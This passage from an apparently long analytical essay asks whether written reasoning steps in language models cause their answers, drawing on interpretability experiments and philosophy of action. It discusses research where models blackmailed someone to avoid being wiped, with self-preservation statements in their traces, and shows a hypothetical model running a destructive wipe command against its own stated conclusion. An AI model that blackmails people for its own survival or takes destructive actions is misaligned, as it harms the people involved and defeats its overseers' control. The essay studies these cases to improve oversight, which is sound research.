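Self-preservation statements had the lowest resilience in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds of removal. Their counterfactual++ importance was about 0.001 to 0.003, while planning sentences scored higher. The ordinary measure had shown little difference between sentence types. Inserting extra self-preservation statements also barely changed the blackmail rate. Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements are closer to rationalisations than to causes.

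If two outcomes are equally likely, a divergence of 0.002 amounts to a shift of about three percentage points. Chance alone would usually make two batches of 100 continuations from the same point differ by more than that. Scores this low suggest either that blackmail was already close to certain when the model wrote these sentences, or that the team's averaging removed much of the noise. If blackmail was already that likely, few sentences at those points could have changed the outcome.

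Part of the higher score for planning comes from how the measure works. A continuation that never mentions threatening Kyle is unlikely to end in a threat to Kyle, so when the team keeps only continuations without the plan, it mostly keeps those in which the model chose to do something else. This would happen even if something other than the planning sentence caused the decision. Remarks about survival don't have this problem, because a model can easily leave them out of a trace that ends in blackmail.

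The model can also keep aiming to survive after the sentence stating that aim is removed. It can still read about the wipe in the emails, and it is prompted to consider what its situation implies for pursuing its goals. One of the paper's examples of a planning sentence is a proposal to expose the affair "unless he cancels the wipe". That sentence makes the aim as clear as an explicit statement about survival would, but it may not be similar enough to one for the filter to catch it.

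Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and do not treat it as definitive, because the model's internal representations may differ from its text. The experiment is good evidence that the blackmail did not require explicit declarations about survival, but much weaker evidence that self-preservation played no part.

### Handwritten edits and the model's own sentences

Resampling can also be used to add a sentence without writing it by hand. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail in one scenario and whistleblowing in another by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested a pause. They wrote some of these sentences themselves and took others from another model's traces or from the same model's traces in a different context. For comparison, they had the model continue from the chosen point many times and picked continuations that began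 with a sentence of the desired kind.

Sentences from outside the context changed the final outcome very little, but some resampled sentences reduced blackmail or whistleblowing by up to 100%. The table shows how often each kind of insertion had no visible effect on the text immediately after it. The last column comes from a repeat of the experiment on mathematics problems.

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | MATH problems |
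|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

A model has no separate record of who wrote a sentence, so the same words would have the same effect whether the model or the experimenter wrote them. The difference must come from the wording and how well it fits the text before it. Macar and colleagues give examples in which the model carries on past a sentence that doesn't fit.

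This could be a problem for tests that corrupt a step, since the model would rarely have written the false version itself. It may be one reason altered numbers often failed to carry through in the 2023 experiment with GPT-4. In the mathematics results, however, handwritten sentences were the least likely to be ignored and resampled ones the most likely. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. An experimenter working on arithmetic therefore can't assume from the blackmail results that handmade edits will understate a step's effect.

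### Importance as a change in expected reward

KL divergence measures how far the answers shift but not in which direction. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* uses a signed measure from reinforcement learning called advantage. Give each finished trace a reward of 1 if its answer matches the original one and 0 if it doesn't. The advantage of a step is then

A = Q − V,

where V is the expected reward just before the step and Q is the expected reward just after it. If 52% of continuations reach the original answer before the step and 94% do so after it, the advantage is 0.42.

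Those figures come from a geometry trace in which the model writes that it may have placed point A wrongly, which leads it to find a sign error. Earlier in the trace, it writes a similar sentence about a possible mistake in setting up the problem, but that sentence had no measurable effect.

The experiments used small Qwen3 models on six sets of mathematics problems, with 50 continuations from each step. With that many continuations, a difference at a single step must be about 0.28 to show up reliably, so the software pools neighbouring steps and looks for points where the expected reward jumps to a new level. It labels a step consequential if the advantage very probably exceeds 0.1 in either direction. For the smallest model, only 1.8% of steps were consequential with thinking mode off, and about 0.5% with it on. The approach works less well when the reward changes gradually. In simulations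 where the reward rose steadily over five steps, the software attributed the rise to a single step 81% of the time.

### Can a reader tell which steps matter?

The team then asked language models to judge each step's advantage using only the question, the full trace and the step. Even a perfect judge could not score 100%, because the measured importance is itself an estimate. The team therefore calculated a realistic ceiling by checking how well half of the continuations predicted the results from the other half. The best untrained judge scored about a ninth of that ceiling on a measure that combines how many of the consequential steps a judge finds with how many of its choices are right.

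Training helped, but mainly on traces that ended in a wrong answer. Trained judges picked the 0.5% of steps they considered most important. In incorrect traces, 55% to 60% of those steps were consequential, close to the ceiling of about 61%. In correct traces, only 8% to 16% were, against a ceiling of 72%. This may be partly because a wrong answer often appears suddenly in the sentence that states it, which makes that sentence easy to spot.

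These results are a reason for caution about picking out decisive steps by reading a trace. Advantage depends on what the model would have written instead, which a single trace doesn't record. A judge that marks an indispensable calculation as important will be wrong by this standard if the model would have done the calculation anyway. The results don't show that the text misrepresents what each step did.

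The network's activations may hold more of this information. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* reports that probes, simple classifiers trained on activations, can reliably identify important sentences with a tiny fraction of the computation that resampling needs. The paper presents this as evidence that resampling scores reflect something real about the model's computation. That seems plausible, since the network is always computing what is likely to come next, but a probe that predicts the score will also miss whatever the score misses.

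### Steps the model would almost always write

Resampling measures the effect of a sentence compared with what the model would otherwise have written. If the model would almost always have written the same thing, resampling produces few alternatives to compare it with.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* includes a proof that makes this exact. Let π be the probability that the model writes the step at that point, and let Q′ be the average expected reward if it writes anything else. Before the step, the expected reward is a mixture of the two possibilities, V = πQ + (1 − π)Q′. Subtracting this from Q gives

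A = (1 − π)(Q − Q′).

Suppose the model always answers 408 after writing step A, and answers 408 half the time after writing anything else. Writing A instead of something else then raises the chance of answering 408 by 50 percentage points, but A's advantage depends on how likely the model was to write A.

| Chance of writing A | Chance of 408 before A | Advantage of A |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 25 points |
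| 80% | 90% | 10 points |
| 95% | 97.5% | 2.5 points |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 points |

Only the first row exceeds the 10-point threshold for a consequential step. The formula implies that resampling without Bogdan and colleagues' filter underestimates the importance of sentences the model keeps writing again, and the same is true for KL divergence, apart from sampling error. Bogdan and colleagues write that resampling without the filter may overestimate the importance of these sentences.

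Discarding continuations that repeat the step recovers the 50 points in principle. But if the model writes A 95% of the time, only about five continuations in 100 remain, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become unreliable with fewer than ten.

The filter does not help when the alternatives lead to the same answer. If a model that skips A always derives 408 by the method in B, then Q and Q′ are both 1 and A scores zero with or without the filter, even though A may have produced the answer in the original run. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* accepts a similar result for a model that evaluates a logical expression and succeeds from any point in the trace. Working out one part of the expression has zero advantage even when the answer logically requires it. The paper argues that zero is correct because the step adds no predictive value. That is reasonable for predicting the answer,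 but not for finding out what produced it.

The paper seems to overlook this when it compares thinking modes. With thinking on, the share of traces in which a correct answer was likely from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. The paper concludes that more problems were "effectively solved before the response begins". But every continuation in that calculation includes a full written solution. A model that can multiply five-digit numbers only by writing out the working, but does so flawlessly, would also have an expected reward of 1 at the start, and every step of its working would have an advantage of zero. Forcing it to answer immediately would show that it had not yet solved the problem.

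## Checking whether internal computation takes the step's place

When a model is forced to answer immediately, a correct answer is harder to interpret than a wrong one. A model that gives 408 without writing out any steps can evidently multiply 17 by 24 internally, but it may not have done so in the run where it wrote out step A.

### How a network can do without a written step

Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention heads bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and weights called the attention pattern determine how much each earlier position contributes. The MLP then processes each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running total for that position, and the network turns the final total into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

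With step A gone, the network can get 408 in at least three ways.

- It can recall the product, if this multiplication came up often enough in training.
- It can calculate in parallel. While the model writes about one thing, its layers can work on another, and later positions can read the result from the activations.
- It can reread the question. The numbers 17 and 24 are still in the prompt, and attention heads can draw on them directly whenever the model writes a figure.

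A parallel calculation may run whether or not step A is there, in which case the calculation and the step could each be enough to produce the answer. Rereading may instead be a backup that runs only when the written figure is missing or doesn't fit.

### A backup can exist without running

Suppose a model gets 408 right every time without a trace. When it writes a trace, its internal computation may contribute to the answer alongside the written steps, go unused, or produce the answer without them. The score without a trace is the same in all three cases, so comparisons like Basu and Chakraborty's can't distinguish them.

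A model that fails a problem without a reasoning trace may still compute a deleted step internally, because it has to replace only that step's work. For example, a model that can't multiply two five-digit numbers without writing out the steps may still be able to supply one missing subtotal.

Looking inside the network gives more direct evidence. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) identifies internal features (recurring patterns of activation) that are active both when a model answers directly and when it writes a trace. Switching off these shared features had a similarly large effect on the answer's probability in both settings. With a trace, switching off every active feature had hardly more effect than switching off only the shared ones.

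So the model also used the features behind its direct answer when it wrote out its reasoning. But it may need the same features to represent 408 whether it calculated the number itself or read it in step A. The result shows that the features mattered, not where their information came from.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

Researchers first studied this kind of substitution by removing parts of the network instead of parts of the text. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) examined how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". The gap between the two names' logits averaged 3.56 in favour of the correct name.

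Three heads in the late layers, which the team named Name Mover Heads, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The team knocked out all three by replacing their outputs with averages from similar sentences about unrelated people, and the gap fell by only 5%. After the knockout, other heads had a direct effect on the output, and the team named the eight strongest Backup Name Mover Heads.

Some of these backups were already active in the intact network. Four behaved much like Name Mover Heads, two attended equally to both names and copied them, and two favoured the wrong name or tracked the subject of the sentence. Some may therefore have been making small contributions that later grew, unlike Billy's rock, which arrives after the bottle has gone.

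Wang and colleagues found the original three heads by changing a head's direct contribution to the output while keeping every other attention head's output at its original value, so no backup head could respond. This is close to holding a backup at its actual value, as Halpern and Pearl do. An experimenter can do this inside a network because they can read and set every activation.

They also tested whether their full circuit of 26 heads, including backups, was complete. Knocking out random sets of heads revealed nothing major missing, but a greedy search found sets whose removal affected the circuit and the whole network very differently. The effects differed by up to 87% of the original gap between the names, so something outside the circuit could still do part of the job.

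### The Hydra effect

Backups can develop without dropout, a training method that encourages spare capacity by randomly switching off parts of a network. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was the cause, but McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without it.

"The Hydra Effect" describes an experiment on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. The experiment replaced the output of a whole attention layer with that layer's output on a different prompt. In the paper's examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer than it had in the intact network. The paper calls this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrows its heads.

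A second change was in the late MLP layers. These normally lower the score of the model's top answer, but they lowered it less after the attention layer promoting that answer was removed. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

McGrath and colleagues describe the first kind of change with a small equation. Let u be the input, let x be the output of a component that normally equals u, and let the final result be

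y = x + f(x, u),

where f is 0 if x = u, and u otherwise. In the intact network f contributes nothing. If an experimenter sets x to 0, then f supplies u and y stays the same. Anyone measuring only y would conclude that x did no work, although x produced the whole result. McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility belongs to the original layer or to the parts that compensate for its loss, and suggest Halpern's work on actual causation as a way to answer. For the intact run the equation does answer it, because f was 0.

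### When compensation is not a backup

Some apparent repair happens without anything replacing the removed part. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several families of models while the models processed ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, then the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3.

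Perhaps 30% of this repair came from normalisation, in which the network divides its running total by a measure of the total's size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so everything left is divided by a smaller number and ends up larger. The rest varied widely from token to token and sometimes overshot, leaving the correct token more likely than before the head was removed. Rushing and Nanda doubted that any single mechanism would explain it.

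*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that components that seem to compensate for a removal were already counteracting the removed signal in the intact network. Suppose one component adds 10 to an answer's score and a second subtracts 40% of whatever the first adds, for a total of 6. Deleting the first component also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by 6 instead of 10. The difference of 4 looks like a repair, even though nothing has taken over the first component's job.

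They tested this on four models that judged statements true or false. In each model one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues weakened this core signal by degrees, through a neutral midpoint to its opposite, and measured how other components responded. A standby that switches on would do nothing until the signal had fallen far enough. Most components responded roughly in proportion instead, following

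E(λ) = own + γλ,

where E is the component's contribution to the verdict and λ is the strength of the core signal, from 1 (normal) to −1 (reversed). A negative γ makes the component a counterweight. Of 81 components that the core could affect, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the team could test on the Mary-and-John task followed the rule, all of them as counterweights.

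The evidence covers one main task, with the verdict read at a single token. The lines are averages over hundreds of statement pairs, so they could look nearly straight even if components switch on at different points for different statements. A component that stops opposing an answer also can't produce that answer by itself. GPT-2 kept 95% of its preference for Mary without the Name Mover Heads, so something else in the network must have supported that answer, either all along or only after the removal.

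So if an answer stays the same after a reasoning step is removed, that is weaker evidence of a second route than it first appears. Rescaling or reduced opposition may partly explain why the answer didn't change.

### What single removals miss

Mueller pointed out in 2024 that removing neurons one at a time can miss ones that matter. If two neurons each activate a third almost fully, removing either changes little because the other still activates it, so the search discards both. Testing every combination is impossible in a large network, so he recommends greedy searches over sets of neurons. He also recommends using more varied data, and adding a signal where it is absent as well as removing it where it is present.

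He classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. He considers preemption an easier case than overdetermination, where researchers don't know where to begin, because they can remove a component they already know about and look for what responds.

Mueller noted that redundancy was common in neural networks but that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, so his worry about it was partly a prediction. When several components promote the same output, their effects usually add up, so removing any one still makes a measurable difference.

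### Editing a written sum

In *Schrödinger’s CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) applied these ideas to reasoning traces. They studied how GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, adds two three-digit numbers. They chose this task because the model might or might not need its written steps to do it.

The model's own traces varied slightly in format, so the team generated 256 traces from a fixed template based on them. For 111 + 435, the template has five steps and splits 435 into 400, 30 and 5.

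| Step | What the model has to write |
|---|---|
| Summation 1 | 111 + 400 = 511 |
| Summation 2 | 511 + 30 = 541 |
| Summation 3 | 541 + 5 = 546 |
| Final 1 | The sum is 546 |
| Final 2 | Output only 546 |

The first experiment changed one number that a step should depend on and checked what the model wrote next. If "511 + 30" becomes "611 + 30", a model that uses the written number should continue with 641. Across the five steps, the model wrote the number that matched the change 39.3% of the time on average.

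At Final 1 the model only has to copy the sum it has just read. It copied the altered sum about half the time and gave the original sum the other half. The line "541 + 5" was still in the trace, so the model could have added those two numbers again. The result therefore doesn't establish Kang and colleagues' conclusion that in at least half the cases the model had settled its answer independently of the trace. Their appendix reports that Final 1 seems to draw on several sources of the original answer.

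In a follow-up on Summation 2, the number 511 appears twice before the model writes 541, once as the result of Summation 1 and once at the start of Summation 2.

| Number changed | How often the next sum changed to match |
|---|---|
| First 511 only | 9.4% |
| Second 511 only | 21.1% |
| Both | 100% |

When only one copy was changed, the written number seemed nearly irrelevant, but when both were changed, the model followed it completely, even though the question still contained the original numbers. Further edits suggested to Kang and colleagues that the model usually went back to the question when the copies disagreed. The final output followed the same pattern. Changing the sum in Final 2 alone never affected the answer given to the user, but changing it in both Final 1 and Final 2 did 99.2% of the time.

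### What the model writes after an error

In the second experiment, the team let the model continue freely after an altered number. Two people sorted 60 continuations into four groups, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted all 3,072.

| What the model did | People | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Followed the error to a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Added a step that steered the sum back to the right answer | 10.0% | 15.7% |
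| Calculated with the error but gave the right answer anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |

The percentages are rough because the 60 continuations came from only five additions, each altered at 12 places, and because the team adjusted Claude's instructions until its labels matched the human labels on 57 of the 60.

Kang and colleagues treat the last two groups as justification of an answer the model already had. In one trace, after an altered 500, the model subtracted 325 to get back to the correct total of 427. It is hard to see how it could have chosen 325 without some internal access to the answer. Corrections are more ambiguous, because the model may have checked the local sum or detected a conflict with a total it had already worked out.

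This evidence comes only from the run after the edit. It shows that the model could reach the answer internally in that run, but not that it had done so before the edit.

### Changing the number inside the network

The remaining two experiments focus on Summation 2 and ask whether the edit itself changes how the model works.

In the third experiment, Kang and colleagues left the text unchanged and replaced activations one layer at a time. To insert 611, for example, they could take its activations from a trace for 111 + 535, where 611 is the correct running total. When they replaced activations in one of layers 5 to 19, the model mostly produced the changed sum. Replacements in earlier or later layers mostly left the original sum in place.

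Their explanation is that the early layers compare a number with its context. If the number is changed before this comparison, the network can still detect the mismatch and take its information from elsewhere. A number swapped in at the middle layers has already passed the comparison in its own trace. A change after layer 19 comes too late, presumably because other positions have already taken the information they use from the original number.

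A variant of the experiment supports this account. The team replaced the activations at every layer up to a chosen one, so that the early layers no longer held the original number either. The results hardly changed. They seem to depend on whether the activations at the number's own position contain some trace of the mismatch when the middle layers process them.

In the fourth experiment, the team altered the text again but controlled the attention patterns. They recorded patterns from 20 other additions, once with intact traces and once with traces given the same kind of edit, and imposed them on the 256 test problems.

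| Attention patterns | How often the model wrote the changed sum |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust to the edit | 21.1% |
| Taken from unedited traces | 73.3% |
| Taken from edited traces | 14.7% |

Imposing patterns from unedited traces made the model use the altered number more than three times as often. Patterns from edited traces had no such effect, so the increase doesn't come simply from imposing patterns from other problems.

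The most natural reading is that the edit switches on a backup. In an unedited trace, the model mostly reads 511 from the text. When the written number is wrong, the model shifts its attention to other sources and still reaches the original sum. Imposing the usual attention patterns blocks that shift, which approximates holding the backup at its actual value. The dependence on the written number then reappears. A test that only edits the text would measure a dependence of 21.1% and underestimate how much the model relied on the number in the original run.

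The approximation is loose. Attention patterns determine where information comes from but not what it is, and the MLPs can still respond to the edit. The patterns also came from other addition problems, so they represent the network's typical behaviour rather than what it did on this problem.

Kang and colleagues also found that, after an edit, the original and the changed sum often both received substantial probability. Both routes were therefore partly active, and Kang and colleagues suggest that an edit shifts the balance between them rather than simply switching from one to the other. If both routes are also active in unedited runs, the case is closer to overdetermination. The output of an unedited run doesn't show whether they are, because both routes lead to 541. Mueller's caveat therefore still applies to this example.

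### How far the result reaches

Three-digit addition is easy, and a network that can do it internally is bound to have backup mechanisms. Kang and colleagues expect similar effects on harder problems, since each step may be easy enough for the network to compute internally when the written step is removed. That seems reasonable for a missing subtotal, but they haven't tested it.

The fixed template also limits the result, because such regular traces may not be typical. With other prompts, and with a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, nearly every step followed the edit either almost always or almost never. Summation 2 was also among the clearest cases. At Final 1, both kinds of imposed pattern made the model use the altered number less than when its attention was left alone, probably because imposing a pattern itself impairs the model somewhat.

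Another objection is that manipulating a representation that normally has no effect may activate a dormant pathway, making the representation look like a cause. Kang and colleagues cite this warning from Makelov and colleagues (2024), though Ahmad and colleagues note that other researchers dispute it. The concern is still fair here because the experiment combines altered text with attention patterns from unaltered text, which never happens naturally. The control condition doesn't reproduce this mismatch, since both its text and its attention patterns come from edited traces.

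The two-copy result helps answer this objection. Changing both copies of 511 did not require forcing an internal state, and the model followed the written number every time, which is harder to attribute to a dormant pathway.

It is less clear how well these findings carry over to deleted steps, because Kang and colleagues altered numbers and did not remove whole steps. The network can detect a conflict when a number is false, but a deletion leaves a gap, which the network might fill by rereading the question in the same way.

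### A step that only provides room

A step can also help when its content doesn't matter. Each extra token gives the network another position at which to run all its layers, and later positions can use the results. Step C, "the result looks reasonable", contains no arithmetic, but the network could still check the product internally at those few positions.

Researchers test whether internal computation takes the step's place by using filler tokens, which carry no information about the problem. Kang and colleagues summarise an early paper on the idea, *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024), as finding that some of the benefit of a trace may come from the extra computation that longer outputs allow. According to *Thinking Without Words* (2026), related work found that adding special pause tokens could improve reasoning.

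For some time it was unclear whether ordinary models benefit from filler without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites an earlier finding that commercial models gained nothing when rows of periods replaced their reasoning. Its own experiments found gains in recent large models on tasks that included solving systems of equations. Accuracy rose with the length of the filler, then levelled off, and fell when the filler became very long.

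How much filler helps depends heavily on the task. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested Qwen3-235B on three artificial tasks. None of the fillers helped with the arithmetic task, while all of them helped with counting variables. When the model multiplied four-digit numbers, a filler of Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5%, but lists of animals, fruits or colours reduced it to almost zero. The gains never matched those from an ordinary reasoning trace.

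One would expect this, because filler gives the network more positions to compute in parallel, but its text is fixed in advance, so it can't serve as working memory for intermediate results.

Extra positions also complicate the comparison with answering immediately. When an experimenter deletes step A but keeps B and C, the model can use the positions in B and C for computation, in addition to using the information in their text. Those positions are absent when the model answers without a trace. A model could therefore fail to produce 408 immediately but still compute it internally while reading text that doesn't contain it.

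An experimenter can try to separate the effect of a step's content from the effect of the room it provides for computation by comparing what happens when the step is deleted with what happens when filler of the same length replaces it. If the model gives the same answer with the filler but not after the deletion, the room probably mattered more than the words. If the answer changes in both cases, the content may have mattered, but the experimenter should try several fillers before concluding that, because the filler itself can change the answer. The lists of animals and fruits ruined the multiplication without removing any working, and *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* suggests that some fillers make the model behave as if it were doing a different kind of task.

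## What it takes for a deliberation to guide an action

A filler token can help a model reach an answer even though the token's content is unrelated to the problem. The token is then one of the causes of the answer, but nobody would call it the model's reason. A model's deliberation can likewise cause an action without being the reason for it. An overseer who reads "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to" wants to know whether this deliberation guided the transfer, meaning that the transfer happened because of the deliberation and in keeping with it. Philosophers have long asked the same question about people. Their examples include thoughts that cause an action without guiding it, and deliberations that guide an action that would have happened anyway.

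### Having a reason and acting for it

Donald Davidson (1963), in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes*, pointed out that a person can have a reason for an action, and perform it, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it". For example, a man who exercises may want to lose weight and think exercise will help, yet exercise only to please his doctor. To say that he acts for the first reason, we must say that he exercises because he wants to lose weight and thinks exercise will help. Davidson argued that this "because" is causal, so to act for that reason, the man must be caused to exercise by that desire and belief.

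Davidson's opponents thought that an action's context could explain it without appealing to causes. In an example from A. I. Melden, a driver nears a turn, knows he ought to signal and how to do it, and raises his arm. Davidson replied that these facts show the driver had a reason to raise his arm, but not that he raised it for that reason, since he might have been waving to a friend.

A reasoning trace may justify an action, but that doesn't show that the trace produced it. Kang and colleagues give the example of a person who has to show their working for 4 + 7. They may recall the answer and then write out steps that justify it but had no part in producing it. A process can also produce the right answer without offering any justification.

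Some philosophers reject Davidson's argument. According to *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength*, the argument relies on cases where someone acts on one reason rather than another, and a causal account can explain these cases only by adding that some reasons are stronger motives than others. Opponents of the causal account can add this too. In *Why are people often rational?*, Capraru agrees that opponents have met Davidson's challenge, but still defends the causal view because people often do what they have reason to do, and this would be a huge coincidence if their reasons did not cause their actions.

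Capraru's argument helps less with reasoning traces. If a model's actions usually match its deliberations, the two are probably connected, but an earlier internal computation could produce both without either causing the other.

### A thought that causes but does not guide

Causing an action isn't enough to guide it either, as Davidson showed in "Freedom to Act" (1973). A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would do it. This thought unnerves him so much that his hold loosens. His desire and belief cause the movement, and they would justify it from his point of view, but he doesn't choose to let go.

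David Armstrong had suggested that the chain of events must roughly match the agent's practical reasoning. This handles the case of the would-be killer whose bullet misses widely but stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim. It doesn't handle the case of the climber, because his plan goes wrong inside him, between the thought and the movement. Davidson concluded that attitudes must cause an action "in the right way", and he despaired of spelling out that way.

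Something similar could happen in a reasoning trace. Suppose a model that manages files writes, "The wipe command would free up space, but it would destroy the backups, so I should ask first." It then issues the wipe command, perhaps because writing the command's name made the model more likely to generate it again. If the sentence is deleted, the model asks first. A deletion test would correctly show that the action depended on the sentence, even though the action went against the model's conclusion.

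Here the mismatch between the sentence and the action shows that the sentence led to the action by accident. If the sentence had ended "so I should go ahead", it would have led to the action in the same accidental way, but the action would have looked guided. Neither reading the trace nor deleting the sentence would have revealed the problem.

### Acting for a reason when a backup stands ready

A deliberation can guide an action that would have happened without it. Harry Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) argues against the principle that people are responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. In its central case, quoted in Di Nucci's *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black can manipulate Jones's brain to make sure that he does, but will step in only if Jones is about to decide against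 it. Jones decides to perform the action for reasons of his own, so Black does nothing. Jones would have done the same thing without those reasons, yet they were the reasons he acted on. This is early preemption, with Black as the backup cause that never operates.

Frankfurt led up to this case with a simpler one. A man decides to do something, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. In one version he panics, and the threat alone drives him to act. In another, he takes the threat seriously and would have given in to it, but he acts on the decision he had already made. In both versions, he would still act without the decision because of the threat, and presumably without the threat because of the decision. Removing either one therefore gives the same result whether or not he acted on his decision.

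*Responsibility and Self Expression* distinguishes guidance control from regulative control, and holds that moral responsibility requires only guidance control. An agent can have this control even if a fail-safe device leaves them no alternative, as long as the device plays no actual role in their deliberation or behaviour.

Davidson tried to keep some dependence in Frankfurt's cases. If outside forces had made Jones do the same thing, Jones would not have done it intentionally, so whether he does it intentionally still depends on him. But Davidson admitted that this is true by definition. In the same way, "408, reached through step A" depends on step A. Including the cause in the description of an effect always makes the effect depend on that cause, but that doesn't show whether the model used A.

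Di Nucci uses a related point against Frankfurt, who proposed in 1978 that a movement is an action only if the agent guides it. If Black takes over Jones's brain, Jones no longer guides anything, so he does not perform the action that Black forces on him, and it is false that he was bound to perform it. Di Nucci considers a reply in which Black interferes only briefly, like a passenger who grabs the wheel to make the car take an exit and then lets the driver carry on. This dispute is about what would have happened if Black had stepped in, so it does not affect the claim that Jones acted on his own reasons when Black did not step in.

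### The coasting driver and the check that found nothing

Frankfurt's 1978 paper, *The Problem of Action*, describes a driver whose car is coasting downhill. She is satisfied with its speed and direction, so she never touches the brakes or turns the wheel. Frankfurt holds that she still guides the car, because she is prepared to intervene if necessary and able to do so more or less effectively.

A verification step may work in the same way. In the 17 × 24 trace, step A correctly works out 408, and step B checks it by subtracting 17 from 425. Deleting B changes nothing because A contains no mistake to catch. The near-zero scores that Zhao and colleagues found for many self-checks would be unsurprising if the calculations before them were usually sound. To find out whether B would correct a mistake, an experimenter has to introduce one, for example by writing 17 × 4 = 78 in step A, which gives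 418.

| Step A | Step B | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Deleted | Whether the model needs the check when nothing is wrong |
| Wrong (418) | Deleted | How often the model recovers without the check |
| Wrong (418) | Correct (408) | How often it recovers with the check |
| Correct | Wrong (418) | Whether it simply follows the later figure |

The difference between the third row and the second measures the check's value on standby:

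standby value = P(408 | A wrong, B kept) − P(408 | A wrong, B deleted).

Suppose these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, so the check rescues the answer in 60% of the cases where A is wrong. If A is wrong in only 2% of traces and the check has no effect in the others, deleting the check from every trace lowers accuracy by just 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012, which would make a highly effective check look almost useless.

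The last row of the table is a control. A model that answers 418 whenever the later figure is 418 has copied the last number without weighing the check against the calculation.

These trials test whether the model acts on a correct check, but not whether it would have written one. To test that, the experimenter must stop the trace after the wrong figure and let the model continue. The final answer is then hard to interpret, because a model can return to 408 by finding the mistake or by disregarding everything it has written. Kang and colleagues therefore object to judging such experiments only by whether the model still gives the original answer, as Lanham and colleagues had suggested. They also suggest that a readiness to correct errors may come from training on human text, since people make small errors when they write and a model has to learn how writers deal with them to predict what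 comes next.

### Is readiness enough?

*Agentially Controlled Action* argues against Frankfurt that being able to intervene is not enough for control. People can hold or deepen their breath whenever they like, and they do so when they run short of oxygen. Frankfurt's account would therefore seem to make every breath an action, even those in deep sleep. But the brainstem normally controls breathing, and even philosophers who favour accounts like Frankfurt's say such breathing merely happens to us.

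The paper explains the coasting driver differently. As she watches the road and judges the car's speed, she keeps deciding to leave the controls alone. If she closed her eyes or became absorbed in memories of an argument at work, she would no longer control the car, even though she could still reach the controls. On this view, guidance consists of small causal contributions throughout the action.

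This matters for step B, whose last figure the model may have calculated or copied from step A. Calculating it would have been a check, even though it found no error, whereas copying it would have checked nothing, like the driver with her eyes shut. Having the model write B again after an incorrect A should reveal a tendency to copy, since B would repeat the error. But this would show only what the model tends to do, and it could have done something else in the original run.

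Treating readiness to intervene as guidance also counts too many agents as guides. Di Nucci suggests in a footnote that, on Frankfurt's account of guidance, Black takes part even when he does nothing, because he could still step in. A reviewer who could have stopped a model's bank transfer, but saw no need to, would then share in guiding it. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) rejects the existing accounts based on Frankfurt's idea because of criticism of this kind, and recommends Elizabeth Anscombe's approach instead.

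I would keep Frankfurt's point in a weaker form.

 A check that corrects nothing can still help to control a calculation, provided that the model carries it out and would heed it.

### Beliefs that rest on one reason rather than another

Epistemologists face a parallel problem about beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines basing as the relation between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it, as opposed to good reasons the person merely has.

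The best-known example is Keith Lehrer's superstitious lawyer (1971). The lawyer's client has committed seven murders, and everyone believes that he committed an eighth. The lawyer trusts a card reading that indicates the client is innocent of the eighth, and he then finds a complicated line of reasoning that proves it. But he badly wants the murderer of all eight victims to have been found, and only his faith in the cards, not the reasoning, is strong enough to overcome this wish. Lehrer thought the reasoning could nevertheless give him knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagreed, because a belief that comes solely from the cards does not seem justified.

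Marshall Swain sided with Lehrer and introduced the idea of pseudo-overdetermination. A reason pseudo-overdetermines a belief if it did not cause the belief but would have done so if the actual cause had been missing and the reason and the belief had both still been present. If the lawyer had had the reasoning and the belief but not the cards, his wish must have been absent too, because it would otherwise have prevented the belief. The reasoning would then have caused the belief, so Swain concluded that the lawyer's belief rests on the reasoning.

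An ordinary removal test examines a different situation from the one in Swain's comparison. If we take away only the cards, the wish determines what the lawyer believes, and he stops believing that his client is innocent. To approximate Swain's comparison, an experimenter would have to remove the actual cause, keep only the runs that still gave the original answer, and find out whether the step produced the answer in those runs.

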